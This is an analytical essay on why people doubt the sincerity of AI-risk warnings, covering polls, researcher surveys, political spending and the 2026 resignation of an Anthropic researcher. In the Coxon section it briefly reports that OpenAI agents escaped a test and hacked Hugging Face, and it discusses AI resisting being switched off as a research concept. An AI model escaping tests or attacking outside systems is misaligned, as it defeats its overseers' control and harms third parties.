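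In their 2023 essay *AI Risks*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" who work on present harms, and "warriors" who talk about national security, and promised to decode the motives behind each camp's language. They agreed with the reformers, and wrote that reformers often draw on an understanding of what it is like to suffer from biased algorithms. They described Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. They said that some warriors were simply after money, though they allowed that others had genuine concerns. Overall, they attributed the kindest motives to the camp they agreed with, as Waytz and colleagues would expect.

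### Sacks against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child frightened of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually a pile of clothes, but Clark thought people who looked at AI would find a real creature. The next day, David Sacks replied on X, accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

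Amodei replied on 21 October with a long public statement. He pointed out that his company sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to hurt them. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a new California law that requires AI developers to publish safety plans, and Amodei noted that it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to different rules in every state, and listed policies of the Trump administration that it had supported.

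The point about revenue is a good answer to the claim that this law would crush start-ups, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic hoped for stricter laws later. Sacks had blamed the company for most of a rush of state regulation, but legislators across the country proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, many about matters such as deepfakes, and one company can hardly have been behind most of them.

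Part of the quarrel had little to do with AI. When the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic one of the good guys, Sacks replied that praise from a leading funder of efforts against President Trump was all anyone needed to know. Hoffman gave money to the other party, but his view of AI was fairly close to Sacks's own. *AI Risks* had quoted Hoffman as saying that the answer was "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it". Sacks's reply is better evidence for the group-conflict explanation than the original accusation, because he was judging Anthropic by who liked it.

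Sacks soon faced the same kind of charge. He had been a venture capitalist before joining the White House, and in November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still held hundreds of technology investments, many connected to AI. He denied any conflict of interest.

### Money in the 2026 elections

By then the camps were raising money to elect their allies. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and, by February 2026, planned to spend about $65 million through them.

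On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic complained that vast sums had gone to the other side, and argued that the rules it wanted would increase scrutiny of companies like itself. A company that wanted only to be left alone could have joined Leading the Future or kept the money, but a cynic could still take the gift as proof of a plan to capture regulators.

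The two sides spent money against each other in a race for a New York seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored a law on the safety of advanced AI. By February, Leading the Future's network had spent about $1.1 million against him, and a committee linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him. The advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplied immigration authorities, and suggested that he had profited from deportations. They hardly discussed AI safety. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, had co-founded Palantir, so at least one donor didn't find such work shameful. The committee seems to have chosen the accusation because it would hurt Bores with Democratic voters.

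### How people who warn about AI explain sceptics

People who warn about AI also attribute their opponents' views to motives. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a post for readers who mostly share the worry, invents several characters who don't. Alan, a manager at a technology company, avoids thinking about extinction because his career will pay for his wife's dream house and his daughter's university. Joep, a respected scientist, learned to deny unpleasant facts as a child because his mother was cold to him. Ada, a young researcher, leaves out her slides on extinction because she fears looking foolish.

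The post acknowledges rational arguments against the danger but says they are outside its scope. Some of its explanations are fairly kind, such as the one about a podcaster who can't picture how a catastrophe would happen. But the sceptics are fictional, so the author could give them any motives he liked, and Joep's unhappy childhood is no better as evidence than Andreessen's remarks about cults.

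A September 2026 headline in The Nation called sceptics "AI risk deniers", which implies that they are refusing to face facts. Amodei attributed his rivals' talk of human control to commercial and political positioning. Bengio was more careful and began with himself. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he wrote about how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that their life's work might be dangerous, and admitted that he had been slow to face the possibility. His admission is better evidence than a guess about a stranger's motives, but it doesn't show that LeCun has the same difficulty.

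The evidence that sceptics have financial motives is about as good as the evidence that AI companies issuing warnings have them. Jensen Huang sells chips, and Meta had open models to protect. These facts fall far short of showing that either would change position if given a different salary or business.

### What rivalry and habit leave unexplained

Sacks had investments and a party to defend, but Anthropic might still have been trying to shape the law to suit itself, as he charged. Rejecting his charge because of his investments would repeat the mistake he made about Hoffman. The way to test it is to read the bills Anthropic supported and see who would have to obey them.

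A universal habit also cannot explain by itself why cynicism rises and falls. People presumably judged motives in much the same way in 2015 as in 2026, yet accusations against people who warn about AI were much rarer in 2015. The camps later had more to lose, first from the licences that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 and then from the slower pace that Amodei called for in 2026. The link that Hughes and Stewart found between threat and harsh judgement would fit both waves of accusations. But the companies were also making and breaking more promises in those years, so the timing also fits the explanation that cynicism is a response to evidence.

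Rivalry also doesn't explain distrust within a camp, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic, or distrust among the many people who belong to no camp. Those people may still have the habit that Kruger and Gilovich described, which affects how people judge their spouses as well as their enemies.

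## Who is cynical, according to surveys of the public and of researchers

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

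### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Quinnipiac's release doesn't show how many people were both concerned about AI and distrustful of AI companies' leaders. But if 73 percent were concerned and 74 percent were distrustful, at least 47 percent must have been both. Only 25 percent were unconcerned, so no more than about a quarter of Americans could have distrusted the leaders and also dismissed the danger. Sampling error could shift these limits by a few points, but most people who distrust the leaders clearly still worry about AI.

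The totals can't show whether distrust makes people more or less worried, since anywhere from 64 percent to nearly all of the distrustful people could have been concerned about survival. They also don't show why people are distrustful. Someone who distrusts a chief executive because she thinks he exaggerates the danger to sell his product is cynical about AI risk, but someone who distrusts him because she thinks he is creating the danger is not.

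In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. This suggests that few people see the warnings mainly as a trick to obtain regulation, since people who thought the danger was invented would have little reason to accept the delay. The 86 percent may include some cynics, because someone can suspect the companies of wanting rules that suit them and still want independent ones.

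It is hard to say how much of this was new in September. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September it was 53 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Opposition to a data centre in people's own community did grow, from 65 to 72 percent, but this may reflect concern about electricity bills. The March release has no question about human survival or trust in AI leaders, so it can't show whether views on either changed with the September alarm, which followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and the company's call for a slowdown.

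The share of people who fear extinction also depends heavily on the question. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about a technology causing the end of the human race, 41 percent were concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters questioned around the start of June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. It is much easier to agree with "concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival" than with "extinction is likely", so it is unsafe to treat the three figures as a rising trend.

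Jain's poll also suggests that people can believe in the danger without caring much about it. Only 6 percent of the voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Such people may ignore a campaigner because they are more worried about things such as rent, though she might assume they think she is a fraud.

### A direct question about sincerity

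Pollsters usually ask about trust in general. In November 2026, for instance, YouGov asked people how trustworthy they think the leaders of major AI companies are in general (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). A low rating could mean that people think the leaders are greedy, reckless or bad at their jobs, so it is a poor measure of whether they think warnings about AI risk are sincere.

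The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. About half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important.

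This is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring cynicism about AI risk, and the result is much lower than the level of distrust. If the two polls describe the same public, nearly three times as many people distrust AI leaders as think their warnings are marketing, and at least 48 percent of Americans distrust the leaders without calling the warnings a sales tactic. Many of these people probably think the leaders are untrustworthy but frightened.

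Most of the same respondents took the risk seriously. The Express Tribune reports that 17 percent called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent thought the risk was very small or absent. That is close to the 26 percent who chose marketing, but they may not be the same people.

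The poll question treats belief and marketing as alternatives, although a chief executive can believe a warning and also use it to sell something. It also covers only AI leaders, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, so the poll doesn't measure how many people would make the same charge against Geoffrey Hinton or a protester. If the evidence explanation is right, far fewer people would do so. A pollster could test this by giving different groups of respondents the same warning, attributed to a chief executive, a professor or someone who had just resigned.

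Even so, the answers are evidence against the strong form of the social media explanation, that platforms taught most people to see warnings as a sales pitch. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post that set off the September alarm drew more than 110 million views on X, and that people widely interpreted a senior colleague's message of support as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. Yet only 26 percent of people surveyed the following week saw the warnings as a pitch. Landymore calls the doubters "a loud minority", which fits the research on outrage, in which people judged a whole network by its angriest-sounding posts.

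As far as these reports show, nobody had asked Public First's question before the post appeared, so the cynical share may have been rising or falling. The poll also can't show where the 26 percent got their view, and social media platforms may have produced much of it. The result is strong evidence only that cynicism about AI leaders' warnings was a minority view among the public.

About half the public thought the leaders meant what they said, even though the leaders were rich and had products to sell. This is weaker evidence against the idea that people habitually assume the worst about motives, since such a habit should have been strongest here. Perhaps people gave the leaders credit for speaking against their own interests, and either hadn't heard the argument that fear helps sell AI or didn't accept it.

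### The motives people see in AI companies

The public is much more suspicious of why AI companies promote AI than of why they warn about it. When CBS News (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 American adults in May, 78 percent thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain more power, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent thought they wanted to make tasks easier.

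At least 49 percent of respondents must have said both that the companies want power and that they want to advance science or medicine. People firmly on one side should find it hard to believe both, because they tend to see good motives on their own side and bad ones on the other. Much of the public evidently sees AI companies as ordinary businesses with mixed motives, which is roughly what their record suggests.

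People's own explanations give the evidence explanation some further support. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), conducted in May, quoted Elon Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental existential risk and asked people whether they trusted him to manage it. The warning impressed many of them, but a majority didn't trust Musk. Several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, which is a complaint about conduct that anyone can check. However, Musk is divisive for reasons unrelated to AI, so distrust of him may not extend to others who warn about AI.

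Blue Rose Research (2026) reports that voters are also suspicious of promises from government and technology industry leaders that AI will make the economy more productive and benefit everyone. Someone who distrusts both these promises and the warnings about AI may be applying the same standard to everyone with a stake in it.

### Party, age and knowledge

Democrats and Republicans differ in their views of AI risk, but the differences do not fit very well with the idea that party rivalry produces cynicism about AI warnings. If it did, Republicans should be the cynical ones, because President Trump dismissed the warnings and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering while advising him. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious in the September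 Economist/YouGov poll. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that Democrats also had less confidence in AI to act in the public interest in an August survey. The table lists these results with those of the other polls.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | AI companies want to give themselves more power | 83% | 75% |
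| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| The Express Tribune, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Rutgers, August | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 44% | 56% |

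Democrats attribute worse motives to AI companies than Republicans do, and they are also more afraid of AI. If distrust of the companies usually led people to reject the warnings, we would expect Democrats to be less afraid. The parties differ by 10 points or less on whether AI or another technology could end humanity, but by more than 20 on whether they are very concerned or consider the risks very serious. Both parties have many worried voters, and Democrats seem to worry more intensely. Some of the difference must come from the questions' wording, since "the risks of AI" can include lost jobs and fake videos.

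Trump voters' answers are particularly hard to explain by party loyalty, because 60 percent of them saw at least a moderate risk after Trump had played it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, although the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. If people don't think the parties differ on AI, party loyalty can hardly explain their answers.

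The Rutgers survey contains one good piece of evidence for the group-conflict explanation. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed from 46 percent. Both groups saw the same advances in AI and the same broken promises by companies, so if they had judged only the technology, their confidence should have moved in the same direction.

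Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 is the obvious explanation, since he made AI development central to his economic plans. Democrats may also have been reacting to what the companies did under him, which would be a response to evidence of a sort. The swap shows that party loyalty can affect trust in this area by about ten points. But the survey asked about confidence in AI, not about why Amodei warns people, so it doesn't show that loyalty produces the belief that warnings are marketing. The Express Tribune and Landymore give party differences for other questions in the Politico poll but not for the one about sincerity, where they would matter most.

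Young adults tend to use social media more, so age is sometimes a rough guide to how much people use it, but the survey results by age are contradictory. In the CBS News survey, people under 30 were the least likely to think AI companies wanted more power, at 71 percent, compared with 81 percent of those aged 45 to 64. Gallup (2026), however, found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell from 31 to 27 percent.

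Social media could explain the Gallup result but not easily the CBS one. Many young adults also have their own reason to resent businesses' use of AI, because they are looking for the entry-level jobs that it may replace. Differences by age therefore give little or no support to the social media explanation.

A better test of the social media explanation would compare people by the platforms they use and where they get their news. The tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, instead divide people by party, age and how much they use AI. A pollster would need to ask Public First's sincerity question along with one about X, Facebook and other feeds, and then compare people of the same age and party. Even a clear difference could arise because cynical people prefer X, so the pollster would ideally question the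 same people again later.

If the evidence explanation is right, cynics should be the people who know the warners' record, but the polls measure only how much people think they know about AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The latter group was also the most likely to be not concerned at all, at 15 percent. These self-ratings may be unreliable, since the Rutgers survey found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. Still, they don't suggest that familiarity with AI generally makes people dismissive.

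### What surveys of researchers measure

AI researchers are better placed than the public to judge the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and many of them doubt it. Severin Field tried to find out why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety.

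The respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. On average, those who knew the least about safety concepts were the least worried. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same aims, such as staying switched on. In one of Field's tables, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In his abstract, he writes that only 21 percent had heard of it at all, which conflicts with the table. By either figure, many experts did not know a central part of the argument for AI risk.

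Field found that respondents fell into two groups. The first saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that it will have no goals of its own and that we can always turn it off. The second saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The first group generally knew less about safety research and wanted human-level AI sooner. But the most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.

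Few respondents dismissed AI risk altogether. While 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their basic concepts better. His data don't show that this would change anyone's mind, because concern may lead people to learn the concepts. People who fear that AI will resist being switched off are probably more likely to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the fear silly. A person may also understand the idea without knowing its name.

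The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only one in ten people replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the topic. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of respondents, or some ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship. Because they were both worried and familiar with the terms, they would account for part of the link between worry and familiarity by themselves. Industry respondents were the most inclined to think the risks overstated, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the whole industry promotes fear, but there were fewer than twenty of them.

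A much larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half gave a probability of 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article argues that the framing of the questions promotes the idea of an AI threat. This sceptical objection may be right. The article also discusses the effective altruism movement's interest in AI risk, which is relevant to why people might commission such a survey but not to whether the researchers answered honestly.

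Concern extends to some experts who neither build AI nor study it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The respondents included former government under secretaries and retired senior officers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Cynics may therefore discount the choice of questions, but that support alone is not a reason to dismiss the answers.

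These surveys measure scepticism about AI risk and provide almost no evidence about cynicism. None of Field's nine statements is about the motives of people who warn about AI. A researcher who thinks the risk is overstated might see Yoshua Bengio as an honest colleague who is mistaken, or as someone who enjoys the attention. Field's results therefore do not support any of the three explanations of cynicism over the others. They do suggest a less hostile explanation for some of the disagreement, which is that the two sides have read different things.

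## The resignation of Jacob Coxon as a test of the explanations

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. His warning about AI, the accusations against him and the main facts about his job, shares and past all came out within about a week. His case therefore comes closer than a poll can to showing how people react when they learn something new about a particular person who warns about AI.

### The thread and the colleagues who agreed

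Coxon, who was 27 and worked on pretraining, posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September. He wrote that he had spent three years doing this research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt."

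Coxon answered an accusation before anyone could make it against him. He evidently knew how people receive such warnings, so the suspicion predated anything he did. He also wrote that executives try to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If that is true, the companies understate their fear in public, whereas the claim that their warnings are a sales pitch requires them to exaggerate it.

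Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete. He said researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. As Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon did not say the safety work was fake. In one post, he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

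Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger thought the company was doing its best but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Hubinger's warning would be a badly designed sales pitch. Investors who think a product could kill them need to hear that the company selling it can control it. Hubinger told them that his company did not yet know how, while it was preparing to list its shares. His 10 percent estimate is a personal guess and therefore poor evidence about the danger, but it is better evidence of what insiders believe, which is what people dispute when they call a warning marketing.

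*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, not people, so the audience was probably smaller. The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in May 2024 had drawn 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

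Paddo thinks the difference was that this time people inside the companies agreed in public. Besides Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, also mentions Hubinger's reply, but adds that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked the website Hugging Face, and that people were already anxious about jobs and data centres. Both accounts are plausible, and the view counts don't show which is right.

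### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's official statement, to CBS, praised the company's safeguards. But Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His essay on slowing down, which came out on 12 September, opened with AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face, two of Coxon's worries.

Paddo compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's thread and found that the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies making such decisions alone, but under Amodei's plan Anthropic would choose its own pace and let outside evaluators watch. Paddo concluded that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon, and that doing so helped him stay in charge.

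On 13 September that was a fair judgement. Saying a sentence on CNN required no sacrifice, and this one made a former employee's attack sound almost like support for the company. The training delay that Amodei announced in November presumably did require one. A cynic may be right that Amodei's reply was clever public relations, but that would reflect only on Amodei, because Coxon could not control what his old employer did with the criticism.

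### The motives people offered

Conservative sites looked for a political motive. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, published on 10 September, Stauffer (2026) connected the warnings with a push for new regulations. Her site, Legal Insurrection, filed the article under "corruption" and "democrats". In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published the same day, Bolt (2026) wrote in Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Townhall's keywords for the article included Senator Bernie Sanders, "Democrat Party" and "AI fearmongering". Stauffer's headline also raised the simpler possibility that the resignation was a publicity stunt.

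On 12 September Tenbarge, who writes a feminist newsletter about culture and media, described the thread as the latest of many apocalyptic announcements that AI companies use to "build market hype" and influence regulation. She treats Coxon as speaking for the industry, although he had just left it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, offered another account on 15 September. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he entered the industry, and had then chosen when to speak with the help of a network of effective altruists who know how to manipulate the media.

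| Charge | Facts that fit it | Facts that fit it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Politics (Stauffer, Bolt) | Sanders announced a coming bill to pause AI development the day after the thread | Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the thread "scary as hell" |
| Industry hype (Tenbarge) | Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and Coxon still held some in OpenAI | He gave up his Anthropic shares and floated a ban on improving models |
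| Effective altruist operation (Goertzel) | A fellowship in 2021, a reported scholarship in 2022 and a plan to do public advocacy | He spent three years helping to make models more capable |
| Publicity (Stauffer) | A newspaper interview arranged in advance and a media tour | Colleagues who kept their jobs confirmed his account |

The political charge has the least evidence behind it. According to paddo, Sanders was drafting his bill before the thread appeared. A senator can use a famous post without having had any part in it, and neither Fortune nor Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview with Coxon, reports any earlier contact between Sanders and Coxon. Evidence of such contact would make the charge worth taking seriously.

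### How long he had worked there

Coxon told Axios on 9 September that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Stauffer wrote the next day that it was six weeks. Tenbarge wrote "about six weeks (or at most a few months)" and linked to a post on X, and Goertzel gave a range of six weeks to four months. Paddo accepted four months but also cited the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, as saying Coxon joined in July. Those two claims can't both be right, because someone who started in July would have worked there for about six to ten weeks.

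Axios adds that employees must stay for six months before they can keep any shares, and that Coxon left two months short. That fits a four-month stay, but Coxon supplied both figures, so one doesn't confirm the other. The six-week version could be true, but writers who stated it as fact after the Axios interview chose the account that made him look less credible and didn't tell readers that he disputed it.

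The mistake also went the other way, in Coxon's favor. His phrase about three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic" makes his time at Anthropic easy to overestimate, and Fortune's headline on 10 September referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". On any account, he spent nearly all of those three years at OpenAI. This error was larger than the one his critics may have made.

His short stay limited what he could have seen. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what pressure would make it do later. He had written in his thread that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are compatible only if he thinks that racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible in itself, which seems to be his view. Readers who expected an insider's report of misconduct would have reason to feel misled.

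### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", Coxon told Axios. His lack of a financial stake is the best evidence against the charge that he was selling something. By the dates he gave, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's record sale of stock to the public. He could have kept quiet for two more months, collected them and then posted the same seven messages. In September he couldn't have known the date of the sale, but he would have known that the company was preparing for one.

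It is harder to say how costly a signal his resignation was, because Axios did not report how many shares he would have received. If he had really been there for only six weeks, he would have had to stay more than four more months to get them, and leaving early would look less remarkable. He also gave up his pay, since he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and OpenAI was also preparing to go public. A cynic could argue that a frightening post about AI makes every leading AI company look more powerful, including OpenAI. But Coxon accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives and suggested a ban on improving its main product. If investors had taken that advice seriously, his shares would have lost value, though giving them away would have been an even stronger sign that he was sincere.

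None of this refutes the charge that he wanted attention. He began a media tour on the day he posted, and he told Time that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A famous resignation would help someone start that career, but a person who believed the public was in danger and had not been told would also want the attention.

### His ties to effective altruism

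Goertzel's evidence concerns what Coxon did before he worked for an AI company. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Goertzel writes that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities. Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

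If all of this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before any AI company paid him, so he did not invent the worry to market a company's products. The charges made by Tenbarge and Goertzel therefore undermine each other. Goertzel also notes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic. If Coxon was carrying out his patron's wishes, he did so by publicly attacking a company in which his patron had invested.

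The ties do weaken his testimony in another way, because someone who expects to find danger in an AI laboratory is more likely to find it. That makes Coxon a less independent witness than a programmer who arrived without worries. Goertzel complains that Coxon presented himself as such a programmer. Coxon didn't claim this in his first post, but many readers would assume it, and he would have done better to mention his past himself.

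Goertzel explains Coxon's career by saying that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation, has long told people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. That advice may well have influenced Coxon. But he spent three years on pretraining research, which makes models more powerful, and that would be strange work for someone whose only aim was to slow AI down. Those years are awkward for Coxon too, because he accepted pay and shares for work he now calls a gamble with people's lives.

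Even Goertzel thinks that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", but he charges that Coxon belonged to an organised movement and planned his announcement. The claim about planning is well supported. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo takes this to be an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it, as happens with product launches. The planning shows that Coxon wanted a large audience, which he would have wanted whether or not he was sincere. It can't explain why Hubinger and others who still worked at AI companies backed him up.

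### Critics who left his character alone

Gary Marcus rejected both Coxon's forecast and the attacks on Coxon's character. Marcus had complained for years about people who warn that AI will kill everyone, so discrediting Coxon would have suited his side of the argument. His response shows that a person can think a warning is badly wrong without attributing it to bad character or motives.

Forlini criticised Coxon's thread for having no proof. It included no emails or screenshots, and no example of a leader who ignored a particular danger. She thought he was more likely to cause anxiety than change. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asked for specific instances of negligence. Forlini's complaint that he offered regulators nothing to act on was a little unfair, since he had suggested a ban, but her request for evidence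 was reasonable. He could in principle have met that request by producing some, whereas nobody can answer the charge of being an operative that way.

On 7 October, the science writer Philip Ball came closer to cynicism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He called Coxon a junior researcher and argued that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions only they can understand. He thought the industry's leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he was not accusing them of lying. His own history of the idea somewhat weakens his argument about the industry, because the earlier warnings he mentions came from Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

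The software engineer Bryan Cantrill titled his reply to the thread *The contagion of fear*, as Willison noted on his blog. The title implies that people are really afraid, even if they caught the fear from their colleagues.

### How the accusations compare with the predictions

Replies on X in the first hours came before anyone could have read about Coxon's shares, so any that accused him of raising Anthropic's value were guesses. But Stauffer, Bolt, Tenbarge and Goertzel wrote their articles after Axios published the interview about his shares on 9 September. The simplest form of the evidence explanation predicts that learning what he had given up would be enough to end suspicion. If that were true, their articles should have been kinder.

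Suspicion did shift, though. Goertzel knew about the shares and mentioned them, but he wrote about ideology and planning instead of accusing Coxon of greed. The group-conflict explanation predicts something like this, because opponents who can no longer allege one motive are supposed to look for another. But an honest investigator who found a fellowship and a scholarship would also have written about them. Goertzel says he believed the ordinary version of the story until his son looked into the details, which sounds like a response to facts. The facts that changed his mind connected Coxon to a movement whose beliefs he had already criticised at length, so he might have reacted differently to a scholarship from a group he liked.

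The motives that critics alleged are the strongest evidence for the group-conflict explanation. Conservative sites linked the same seven posts to Sanders and the Democrats, a critic of powerful technology companies saw a campaign by billionaires, and a man who wants to build human-level AI saw a conspiracy of people who want to stop it. Part of this pattern may come from knowledge rather than hostility, since people notice connections in the subjects they already write about. Party loyalty also did not predict the reaction of Cruz, who was as alarmed as Sanders.

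After September, the accusations widened from Coxon to effective altruists in general. On 29 October, Wang (2026) alleged in the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION* that effective altruists were making a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown, using political committees, charities and research groups. On 9 November, Digital Journal's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the movement faced accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Campaigners do plan their efforts, including those who oppose AI regulation. What Coxon gave up is irrelevant to these accusations because they are no longer about him.

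The case gives mixed support to the social media explanation. The warning spread further than any accusation mentioned here, none of which came close to its 169 million views, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Also on Instagram, Tenbarge reposted a sceptical thread from Bluesky, another social network, and received many messages. Some came from anxious people, and others from people who couldn't see why an industry would benefit from saying that it was working towards human extinction. She wrote her article partly to give them the cynical explanation. Her repost is a small example of an accusation reaching new people through social media, although she chose to share it and no ranking system had to promote it.

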